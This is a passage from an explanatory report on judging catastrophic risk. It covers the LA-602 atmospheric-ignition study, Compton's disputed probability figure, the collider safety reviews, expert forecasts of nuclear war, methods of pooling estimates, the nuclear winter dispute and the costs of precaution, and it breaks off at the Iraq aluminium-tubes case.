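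The calculation also required the chance that two colliding nuclei would fuse. Physicists express this as a cross section, the target area that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns. Because no measurements were available, LA-602 assumed that nuclei fused whenever they touched, which gave a cross section of two barns. In a second version of the calculation, slower nuclei fused less often because of their electrical repulsion. Experimenters at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction in the 1950s, without being told what the figures were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen proved less likely to fuse than LA-602 had assumed.

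The air would lose energy mainly through radiation. In air this hot, electrons break free of their atoms and take up energy from the nuclei. As the electrons swerve past nuclei, they emit X-rays, which carry the energy away. The authors argued that even in a fireball large enough to trap the X-rays, the air would be too cool to sustain fusion, because the trapped radiation would absorb far more energy than fusion could supply.

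They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It falls as the temperature rises, which they found "disquieting", and reaches its minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. The air would still lose energy 60 percent faster than it gained it at that temperature, even under the exaggerated assumptions.

The authors had left a further energy loss out of that ratio. In a large hot region, X-rays on their way out collide with fast electrons and take more energy from them, an effect related to Compton scattering. This loss grows with the size of the region, and they calculated that it would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

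A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air to start the reaction. The alpha particles that carry the energy travel about 57 metres, so they would escape from a much smaller hot region into cold air. Heating the nuclei in a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV takes more than 20,000 megatons of energy, about a million times Trinity's yield. The authors thought that at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy could go into this heating, so a bomb would need about a hundred million times Trinity's yield. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded 50 megatons.

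They also checked some other ways the atmosphere could ignite. Steam from the oceans would add hydrogen to the air, but hydrogen reacting with nitrogen could not contribute much. The fragments from one fusion reaction also could not keep the process going by striking fresh nitrogen. Neutron measurements had found peak cross sections of only about an eighth of a barn, compared with the two barns assumed for the main reaction.

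The abstract of LA-602 calls a chain reaction in air "impossible", but the closing paragraphs allow a "distant probability" that some more complicated form of burning could sustain itself. The authors add that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might be "catastrophic on a world-wide scale" because of ground shock and radioactive contamination. They call further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

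Later work strengthened the conclusion that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, revived the fear of ignition in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told the government in *LLL Comments on "The Ultimate Catastrophe"* (1975) that neither air nor sea could sustain the reaction, even with unrealistically powerful bombs. Four years later two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that ignition would require oceans with twenty times their actual deuterium and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

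Calculations like these address only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, had raised a broader objection in March 1946, before a planned underwater test. He admitted knowing little nuclear physics, but wrote that even the best human intellect lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen in new territory. Stirling calls this condition ignorance. The physicists could reduce it by checking more reactions, but they could not prove that their list was complete.

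### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number about atmospheric ignition comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement, not from LA-602. In the article, the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", but that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. People still use the story, including in arguments about AI.

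It is hard to see what calculation could have produced the figure. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss, and gives no probability of disaster. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent found nothing in LA-602 from which anyone could derive such a probability. When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". In 1976 Bethe had instead blamed Buck for misunderstanding Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton had not seen the calculations.

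Some of the interview may be second-hand. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, noticed that many of Compton's remarks in the interview repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, including the remark that even enslavement by the Nazis would be preferable to risking the end of humanity. If Compton meant that literally, he would not have accepted three chances in a million.

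Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably gave Buck the figure. Compton lived for another three years after the article appeared and apparently never corrected it, although it portrayed him as gambling with humanity. If Kent is right, the figure is evidence of the risk Compton considered tolerable, but still not of a risk anyone had calculated.

Even a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere meant about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. That figure is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the deaths it would cause, given a world population of about 2.3 billion in 1945. The odds have changed in retelling, and Horgan gives them as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

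### The reaction that Bravo's designers left out

The 1954 Bravo test shows that capable nuclear physicists can get a calculation badly wrong. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. The designers treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as inert. But fast neutrons break up lithium-7 too, producing tritium and leaving a neutron free to cause further reactions. The bomb therefore had much more usable fuel than the designers had expected.

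Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 did not consider how neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction cannot ignite the air, but weapons tests roughly doubled the atmosphere's share of carbon-14 in the 1960s. Carbon-14 accounts for much of the long-term death toll in some estimates of fallout.

Bravo's yield was about 2.5 times the prediction, an error larger than LA-602's smallest safety factor of 1.6. That factor alone would therefore give little protection against an ordinary modelling mistake. The volume argument is much stronger, because even a tenfold error would hardly affect a hundred-million-fold shortfall.

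The two calculations also had different purposes. Bravo's designers wanted their best estimate of the yield, which could turn out too high or too low. LA-602 calculated a limit by deliberately overstating the danger. A missing reaction would make that limit wrong only if its effect outweighed all the overstatements combined.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used Bravo to illustrate a general problem. When a safety report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. The overall probability must also include the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

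P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, the argument has a 0.1 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe if it is flawed is 0.1 percent. The first term is about 0.000000001, and the second is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

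Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can go wrong: the theory, the model that applies it to a case, and the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because nobody yet knew of radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. Bravo's designers had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to an arithmetic error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

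To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. One analysis of biomedical research estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is only a rough guide to physics. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that serious errors may be rarer there, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

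A mistake could just as easily make an estimate near 50 percent too high as too low, but the true probability could hardly be any lower than the report's one in a billion, and it could be much higher. Ord and colleagues also considered the chance that their own method was wrong. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that the report's figure should stand, a 10 percent chance that one in a million is right brings the overall probability to about one in ten million.

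The least certain number in the example is the risk if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues simply assumed. A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion, so the risk could be lower than their one in a thousand. If it were one in a million, the total would fall to about two in a billion. With their original numbers, the total for Trinity would be about one in a million, below Compton's reported limit of three in a million. If the chance of a flaw were then raised from 0.1 to 1 percent, the total would be about ten in a million, above the limit. The formula helps show what a safety report leaves out, but it is not enough to decide a case when nobody can justify its inputs.

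### The collider reviews

Physicists faced the same problem half a century later with particle colliders. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that in July 1999 a magazine printed a reader's letter asking whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible and that another disaster, involving strangelets, was "not plausible", but news coverage spread the worry anyway.

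A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, particles that ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter, growing until it had consumed the earth.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza, Wilczek and a fourth physicist listed four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to matter, the lumps would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Theory gave reasons to doubt each one.

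They also looked for natural versions of the experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. A second group, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, argued that dangerous strangelets formed in space would end up in stars and make them explode, so the observed rate of exploding stars also puts an upper limit on the risk. The table gives both groups' limits for ten years of operation, as Kent reports them, and the expected deaths if the risk equalled each limit, assuming a world population of 6 billion.

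| Evidence | Upper limit on the risk | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon's survival, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon's survival, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon's survival, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Exploding stars, rapid destruction of the earth | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, slow destruction of the earth | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

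Dar's group called their limits "safe and stringent" and said that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But over that period, a limit of 1 in 50 million per decade allows about a 63 percent chance that the earth would be destroyed. The first version of the Brookhaven review had described an even weaker limit, about 1 in 10,000, as "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew the phrase after Kent objected. Kent believes that the government approved the experiment partly on the basis of the original version.

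De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. If he meant that the result does not predict deaths, he was right, and Kent says so too. The evidence is consistent with a risk of zero, and the limits are weak partly because too few sufficiently similar events have occurred in nature to justify stronger ones. But Kent's multiplication is a fair test of anyone who offers the limit alone as reassurance, because Brookhaven could hardly have obtained permission for an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

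A better answer from Jaffe and colleagues was that their case did not depend on the limits. "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", they wrote. To defeat the argument from the Moon, for example, one has to assume that strangelets form only in collisions of gold nuclei at RHIC's energies or above, and only at rest relative to the collision. This assumption removes the evidence of safety without making strangelets any more likely. The point bears directly on the uncertain term in Ord's formula, because it gives a reason to think the risk would be tiny even if part of the safety case failed.

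Ord and colleagues replied by pointing to an actual flaw in the experts' reasoning. The earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it by using estimates of when planets form, since frequent disasters would make it surprising to find observers on a planet that formed as late as ours. They concluded that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year. The experts had missed the flaw, but correcting it gave no reason to think the collider was dangerous.

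CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, commissioned a similar review before starting its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Ellis, Giudice and colleagues calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that cosmic rays hitting the earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes of collisions. The comparison is imperfect because anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving fast and may pass straight through the planet, while the LHC's products could be slow enough to stay.

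The review therefore gave several reasons to think that black holes posed no danger. Any that formed should decay almost at once. If they did not, electrically charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the earth and the sun, with no visible effect. If they were somehow both stable and neutral, very dense stars would have captured them, and any kind able to consume the earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago. Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

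Ord and colleagues praised this structure because the case for safety can still rest on a later argument if an earlier one fails, but they did not think it was enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the whole case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no argument in the review for a figure that low. The physicists could answer that the review contained no argument for a higher figure either, and that dangerous black holes would not be likely merely because current theory about them was wrong.

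The two approaches can give vastly different estimates. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, an LHC reviewer, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The article counters that the chance of an error in the assessment might be one in ten or one in a hundred, and that this chance mostly determines the upper bound on the risk. But an upper bound that high assumes that any error would mean disaster. The LHC's years of harmless operation have not settled the matter, because they would be likely whether the risk was zero or one in a million.

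Both sides' arguments favour having outsiders check the work. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent recommended that one team make the case for safety and another look for flaws in it. Ord and colleagues wanted independent groups to repeat the calculations, and a panel with expertise beyond theoretical physics. Four of the five people who wrote the LHC review worked at CERN.

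## Estimating likelihood and severity when experts differ: nuclear war and nuclear winter

Nobody can rule out nuclear war the way physicists hoped to rule out atmospheric ignition. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing nuclear war therefore needs some idea of how likely it is and how many people it would kill, and specialists disagree about both.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how well people predict events, ran the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far. It questioned 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). Specialists needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. To get a spread of opinion, the researchers asked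 candidates to nominate two people who would agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would not.

The main question was how likely it is that, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The researchers also asked a sample of the American public this question.

| Group | People | Median forecast | Middle half of the forecasts |
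|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| American public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

A 5 percent chance spread evenly over the 21 years from 2024 is about 1 in 410 each year, and a 1 percent chance is about 1 in 2,100. The specialists' forecasts differed from each other even more than their median differed from the superforecasters' median. Those with high forecasts cited conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technology and the decay of arms control, while those with low forecasts cited the decades without nuclear use since 1945, and some added that killing 10 million people would take an extensive attack on major cities.

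It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within six months. The specialists know more about the weapons, but people who think nuclear war is likely may be more inclined to make a career of preventing it.

Events so far give little evidence about which group's forecasts are more accurate. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 79 specialists, whose median forecast was a 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred. The chance of that outcome was 80 percent under a 20 percent forecast and 99 percent under a 1 percent forecast, so it favours the lower forecast by only about five to four.

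Other surveys asked about different events. The 50 security experts in PS21's *Experts see increased risk of nuclear war* (2015) put the chance of a major nuclear war within twenty years at 6.8 percent. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) ran a pilot study of how far skilled forecasters and specialists agree on the chances of nuclear use and later escalation. It treated disagreement as a rough measure of the forecasts' uncertainty.

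Williams and colleagues also asked what would lower the risk. Both groups preferred two of the six general policies they considered. One was a secure communications network connecting the leaders of all nuclear-armed states in a crisis. The other was a "failsafe review", in which each state looks for ways its own systems could cause a mistaken or accidental launch.

| Policy | Specialists' median cut in risk | Superforecasters' median cut in risk |
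|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% |
| All six general policies | 50% | 42% |

Nobody whose answer the researchers analysed thought the network would increase the risk. But 8 percent of specialists and 11 percent of superforecasters thought that ending the American president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike would make a catastrophe more likely. Some of them worried that the change would slow the United States down in a crisis and make its deterrent less credible.

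The two groups' median estimates of the risk differ fivefold, but the groups agree that the communications network should come first, so a government can build it without deciding who is right. It would need to know more before adopting an expensive measure. The median specialist thought the network would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points, and the median superforecaster thought 0.1 points. If a catastrophe killed exactly 10 million people, those reductions would prevent 85,000 and 10,000 expected deaths, respectively. At $10 million per death, the value implied by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example for radiation protection, preventing them would be worth $850 billion and $100 billion. A $300 billion measure with the same estimated effects would be worth its cost by the specialists' estimate but not by the superforecasters'.

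These figures for the policies are also opinions, and 50 of the 151 respondents gave at least one answer that contradicted their other forecasts or their written reasons. For example, a respondent might say that the risk would be lower than their overall estimate both if an event happened and if it didn't. The researchers dropped the contradictory answers, which made up less than 5 percent of the total.

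### Turning several estimates into one

Suppose three experts put the probability of a nuclear war at 5 percent, 1 percent and 0.1 percent. The simple average of their estimates is about 2 percent.

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so the three experts' odds are 0.0526, 0.0101 and 0.0010. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 0.0081, which converts back to a probability of 0.8 percent. A government could therefore receive a combined estimate of 2 percent or 0.8 percent from the same three experts, depending only on the averaging method.

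The methods also respond differently to an extreme opinion:

| Three estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 1%, 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 1% |
| 5%, 1%, 0.0001% | 2.0% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 50%, 1%, 0.1% | 17% | 2.1% | 1% |

In the second row, one very confident optimist lowers the geometric mean tenfold but barely changes the plain average. In the third, one pessimist raises the plain average more than eightfold. Williams and colleagues reported medians because they are simple and little affected by extreme answers. Two of their specialists put the risk of catastrophe at exactly zero, and either answer alone would have made the geometric mean for all 110 specialists zero.

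*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the case for the plain average of the experts' probabilities when read as advice to someone who does not know which expert to trust.

If exactly one of the three experts is right and each is equally likely to be that one, the probability of war is the average of their estimates of 5 percent, 1 percent and 0.1 percent, because each estimate has a one-third chance of being correct. Ord and colleagues used the same reasoning when they accounted for the chance that a safety argument is flawed.

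The geometric mean treats new evidence more consistently. Suppose a crisis makes everyone multiply their odds of war by ten. The three estimates rise to 34.5, 9.2 and 1.0 percent, and their plain average is 14.9 percent. Averaging first and then multiplying the odds by ten gives 17.2 percent. The geometric mean gives 7.5 percent in either order. *Support for geometric pooling* cites a related proof about experts who start from shared beliefs and then learn different things. Except in trivial cases, a weighted arithmetic average of their opinions cannot match what a fully rational person would conclude from them.

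Whether to combine experts' estimates with the geometric mean or the plain average should depend on why the experts differ. The geometric mean is reasonable if they agree on how wars start but weigh the details differently. Nuclear specialists, however, often disagree about how wars start, including whether deterrence is robust or fragile, and at most one of those views can be right. That favours the plain average, which also prevents one expert's very low estimate from largely cancelling out another's high one.

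Both methods can give the wrong answer when experts have different evidence. Two analysts might both start from a 1 percent risk, and each might then find a different warning sign that triples the odds, so that each now says about 3 percent. Any average of their answers is about 3 percent, but someone who knew about both signs would multiply the odds by nine and say about 8 percent. If both analysts had found the same sign, 3 percent would be correct.

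Experts count as independent if they use different data or methods, so that their errors have different causes. Nuclear specialists draw on the same history and many of the same books, so their errors are likely to be correlated. If the errors of n equally good experts have a correlation of r between each pair, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the average of 110 specialists is about as accurate as that of five independent ones.

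A range is more useful than a single number when the decision changes within it. If a measure is justified whenever the risk exceeds 0.05 percent, all three experts in the first example support it, and there is no need to combine their estimates. If the threshold is 1.5 percent, the plain average is above it and the geometric mean is below it, so a single figure would hide the disagreement that affects the decision. Some decision rules avoid probabilities altogether, but they have their own drawbacks.

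Ranges have a drawback too, because readers tend to turn them back into single numbers. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* (Smithson, 2015) reanalysed a survey in 24 countries about phrases such as "very unlikely" in climate reports. People gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each phrase meant. Three quarters of the time, the best estimate was within five percentage points of the middle of the range. Someone who hears "0.1 to 5 percent" may likewise remember 2.5 percent, even if most experts said 1.

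### How people treat advisers who contradict each other

In three studies reported in *Conflict aversion* (1999), the Australian psychologist Michael Smithson found that people generally prefer advisers who agree on a vague answer to advisers who contradict each other, even when the two kinds of advice contain equivalent information. People also rated the contradictory advisers as less credible.

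The preference was strong when the uncertain outcome was good, but people split almost evenly when it was bad. When a bad outcome was likely, they tended to prefer the contradiction, perhaps because the more hopeful adviser might be right. A small chance of nuclear war is a case of an unlikely bad outcome, so these results give little reason to expect a strong preference either way.

Cabantous and colleagues surveyed 80 American insurers, most of them actuaries. Each participant priced insurance for three situations, with a different hazard and a different kind of uncertainty in each. At a 1 percent risk, the expected claims were $1,000 per home each year.

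| What the two modelling firms said | Average one-year premium |
|---|---|
| Both said 1% | $1,281 |
| Both said 0.5% to 2% | $1,596 |
| One said 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 |

The 4.5 percent difference between a shared range and contradictory advice could easily be due to chance, and so could the higher premiums for contradictory advice on floods and hurricanes. Only the result for house fires, where contradictory advice led to lower premiums, was statistically significant, and only barely. The study is therefore poor evidence that insurers charge more when experts openly disagree than when they give a shared range, although an earlier survey of French actuaries had found that they did.

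For fires, all 26 insurers who heard both firms say 1 percent thought the firms competent, compared with 15 of the 25 who heard them contradict each other. Disagreement made almost no difference for hurricanes, where 66 percent thought the firms competent when both said 1 percent and 69 percent did when they contradicted each other. About half the insurers found it unusual that two firms gave the same exact probability for a hurricane. People seem not to hold disagreement against experts when they know the question is hard.

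The public may be less forgiving of disagreement. In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) asked 100 British and American adults to imagine decisions such as buying a new medicine, with advice from two bloggers. Half the participants read that both bloggers put the chance of success at 30 to 70 percent, and the rest read that one said 30 percent and the other 70. The agreeing bloggers scored 41 out of 100 for credibility, and the contradictory ones scored 24. On average, participants considered the uncertain option as good as an exact 45 percent chance of success when the bloggers agreed, and an exact 38 percent chance when they contradicted each other.

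A second experiment, with 195 people, varied the advisers' occupations. When advisers disagreed, doctors' credibility fell from 62 to 51 and politicians' from 41 to 26. But 36 percent of participants did not think less of advisers who disagreed. In a third experiment, offsetting the loss of credibility weakened the effect of disagreement on people's choices.

*Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* complicates these findings. Participants treated conflicting and vague information alike when they chose between a small certain sum and a larger uncertain one. They strongly avoided conflicting information only when they had to choose directly between conflicting and vague information. However, Zhu and colleagues found a difference in their first experiment even though each person saw only one kind of advice.

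An expert committee therefore has an incentive to negotiate a shared range, which may make the committee look more credible without adding any knowledge. Publishing competing judgments, as Stirling recommends, may somewhat reduce public trust in experts, but probably has less effect on officials who already know that the subject is difficult.

### Nuclear winter

Estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill depend heavily on the effects of smoke. Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that soot from burning cities would block enough sunlight to cool the earth and ruin harvests, including in countries that were not bombed.

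In December 1983, Richard Turco, Owen Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the best-known early calculation of nuclear winter, called TTAPS after their initials, in Science. They calculated that after a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in the interior of northern continents could fall to between −15 and −25 °C, and that even 100 megatons might have severe effects if used on cities. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, without winds, seasons or the warming effect of the oceans.

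Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model that included some of what TTAPS had left out. They found milder cooling that depended strongly on the season. In Foreign Affairs in 1986, they wrote that the original apocalyptic conclusions had a "vanishingly low level of probability", and people began to call the milder outcome "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider still thought that disrupted food supplies could kill more people than the explosions.

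Starting in 2007, Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues revived the more severe forecast with models that could follow the smoke for a decade. In their simulations, sunlight heats the soot, which warms the surrounding air and rises with it into the upper stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. They calculated that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on Indian and Pakistani cities would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and cool the world by about 1.25 °C. A war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes would cool it by 7 or 8 °C. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a review of this research, cooling would begin within weeks and peak two to three years after the war.

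Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos disputed how much soot would get that high. In 2018 they simulated the fire after a nuclear explosion, using a suburb of Atlanta as their model city, and scaled the result up to 100 bombs. The simulated fires produced almost 4 million tonnes of soot, but only about 0.2 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, too little to have a lasting effect on climate. Robock's group objected that an American suburb contains much less fuel than a crowded South Asian city, and that the fire simulation was too short. The Los Alamos group stood by its conclusion.

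Multiplying five quantities shows how such a gap can arise:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned × share of soot that rises high enough

Suppose 100 bombs each burn 13 square kilometres, about the area destroyed at Hiroshima. If every square metre holds 200 kilograms of fuel, all of it burns, 2 percent becomes soot and 80 percent of the soot reaches the stratosphere, then about 4 million tonnes of soot get there. With half the fuel and only 5 percent of the soot rising that far, the total is 0.13 million tonnes, 32 times less. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that two groups can agree on the bombs and the climate model and still disagree about whether there would be a nuclear winter. More fuel per square metre produces both more soot and a stronger updraft to lift it.

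Real fires have given each side some support. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to affect the climate far away, but it stayed low and the effects were mostly regional. In 2017 smoke from Canadian forest fires rose through the stratosphere as sunlight warmed it. This confirmed an important part of Robock's mechanism, though it did not show how much soot a burning city would produce.

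The largest estimates of deaths come from combining these climate results with a model of the food supply. In Nature Food in 2022, Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that about 255 million people would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year after a war with 5 million tonnes of soot, and more than 5 billion with 150 million tonnes. These totals assume that the soot reaches the stratosphere and that international trade in food stops. If Reisner's result is right, most of the 255 million would not starve, though the bombs would still kill people directly. Continued trade and emergency food production could also lower the toll, while a collapse of transport within countries could raise it.

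In 2021 the US Congress ordered a review of the atmospheric effects of nuclear war other than fallout (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The resulting study, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), covers four scenarios, from a single explosion to a large exchange, and traces each from the fuel and fires through the smoke to the effects on society. The committee found major uncertainties at every stage. It recommended that several groups run their models on comparable cases, which could show whether the results differ because of the assumptions about fuel or because of the models themselves.

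The committee also wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That would help governments weigh probabilities, but researchers should still include the extremes, since a 5 percent chance of 5 billion deaths adds as much to the expected toll as a certainty of 250 million.

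In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel to examine the effects of nuclear war from the first days to decades later, including radiation, which the American study left out. The panel's report is due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Pugwash's *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026) summarises a meeting at which the panel's chair, the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, described its task. Topics at the meeting included supply chains and food security as well as climate.

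The panel has 21 members and first met in September 2025. The Japan Times reported that Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair and a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, said the members hoped to show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". Even the 2022 famine study does not support that conclusion. Governments that already distrust the panel will find its report easier to dismiss if a leader appears to have chosen the conclusion beforehand.

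### Whether settling the dispute would change a decision

Better research on nuclear winter is worth more to a government if some result would change what it does. Sagan thought the 1983 findings clearly implied that the superpowers should reduce their arsenals below the level that could trigger a climatic catastrophe, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads.

In a March 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible, stressed the uncertainties, and argued that the prospect strengthened the case for policies it already favoured, including deterrence and missile defence. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the research had been a great stimulus to Soviet leaders to act. But he was speaking long afterwards, and economic strain and the fear of war itself also gave him reasons to seek arms cuts.

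Settling the dispute might have little effect on the size of the largest arsenals. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile. If Robock is right that 100 small bombs on cities could cause a famine, even a 90 percent cut would leave enough to cause one. If Reisner is right, a large war would still kill hundreds of millions of people directly, which is a strong reason to avoid one. A government that keeps its weapons to deter such a war for that reason could keep the same policy whichever of them is right.

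Targeting depends more on whether the severe models are right. Missile silos in open country contain little to burn, whereas cities contain a great deal. If the severe models are right, a country that attacked an enemy's cities could starve its own people even if the enemy never fired back. Military planners would then have a selfish reason to avoid striking cities and the bases and factories near them. According to defensehub, *Reevaluating the Unthinkable* (2024), by James Scouras, Lauren Ice and Megan Proper of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that American deterrence policy concentrates on the direct effects of war and neglects this kind of risk.

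How high the smoke would rise matters most to countries without nuclear weapons. A war between India and Pakistan might do little harm in West Africa or South America if the smoke stayed low, but cause hunger there if it rose higher. These countries cannot choose the targets, but they can store grain, plan for rationing and agree in advance to keep food trade open. Some of that preparation would be useful even if the Los Alamos model is right, because large volcanic eruptions also cool the earth and damage harvests, as Tambora did after it erupted in 1815. The dispute does affect how much grain to store, because a reserve for one bad harvest would not last through the several years of cooling in Robock's simulations.

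## Counting the harm that precaution can do

A precaution can kill people in several ways, and a decision maker has to weigh those deaths against the ones the precaution might prevent.

| Source of harm | What to estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The measure itself | Deaths and injuries it causes directly | A vaccine has a rare side effect |
| The substitute | Harm from whatever people use instead | Coal plants replace nuclear plants |
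| The expense | What people give up to pay for it | Households heat their homes less |
| Other people's reactions | What a rival or target does in response | A bombed state moves its weapons work into hiding |
| Lost information | What nobody can find out afterwards | Inspectors lose access to a site |

A simple ratio shows how likely a danger must be before a precaution does more good than harm:

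break-even probability = harm the precaution causes ÷ harm it would prevent if the danger is real

Suppose closing a chemical plant would cause 10 deaths because a hospital would lose its supply of a drug. If the plant is as dangerous as some experts fear, closing it would prevent 1,000 deaths. The break-even probability is 1 percent, above which closing the plant would, on average, prevent more deaths than it causes. An official who can't estimate the probability exactly may still be able to judge whether it is above or below 1 percent.

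### Iraq's aluminium tubes

A preventive war is an attack on a state to remove a danger that is not yet imminent. The American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was partly a precaution against nuclear weapons, and much of the evidence for them consisted of aluminium tubes.

In March 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength alloy tubes. The tubes might have been meant for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to separate out the form that bombs need, or for the bodies of 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, by a panel President Bush appointed in 2004, traces the agencies' dispute over their purpose.

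| Organisation | What were the tubes for? | Was Iraq reviving its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Probably rockets | Yes, because of other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Probably rockets | At most, to a limited extent |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Probably rockets | It found no evidence of this |

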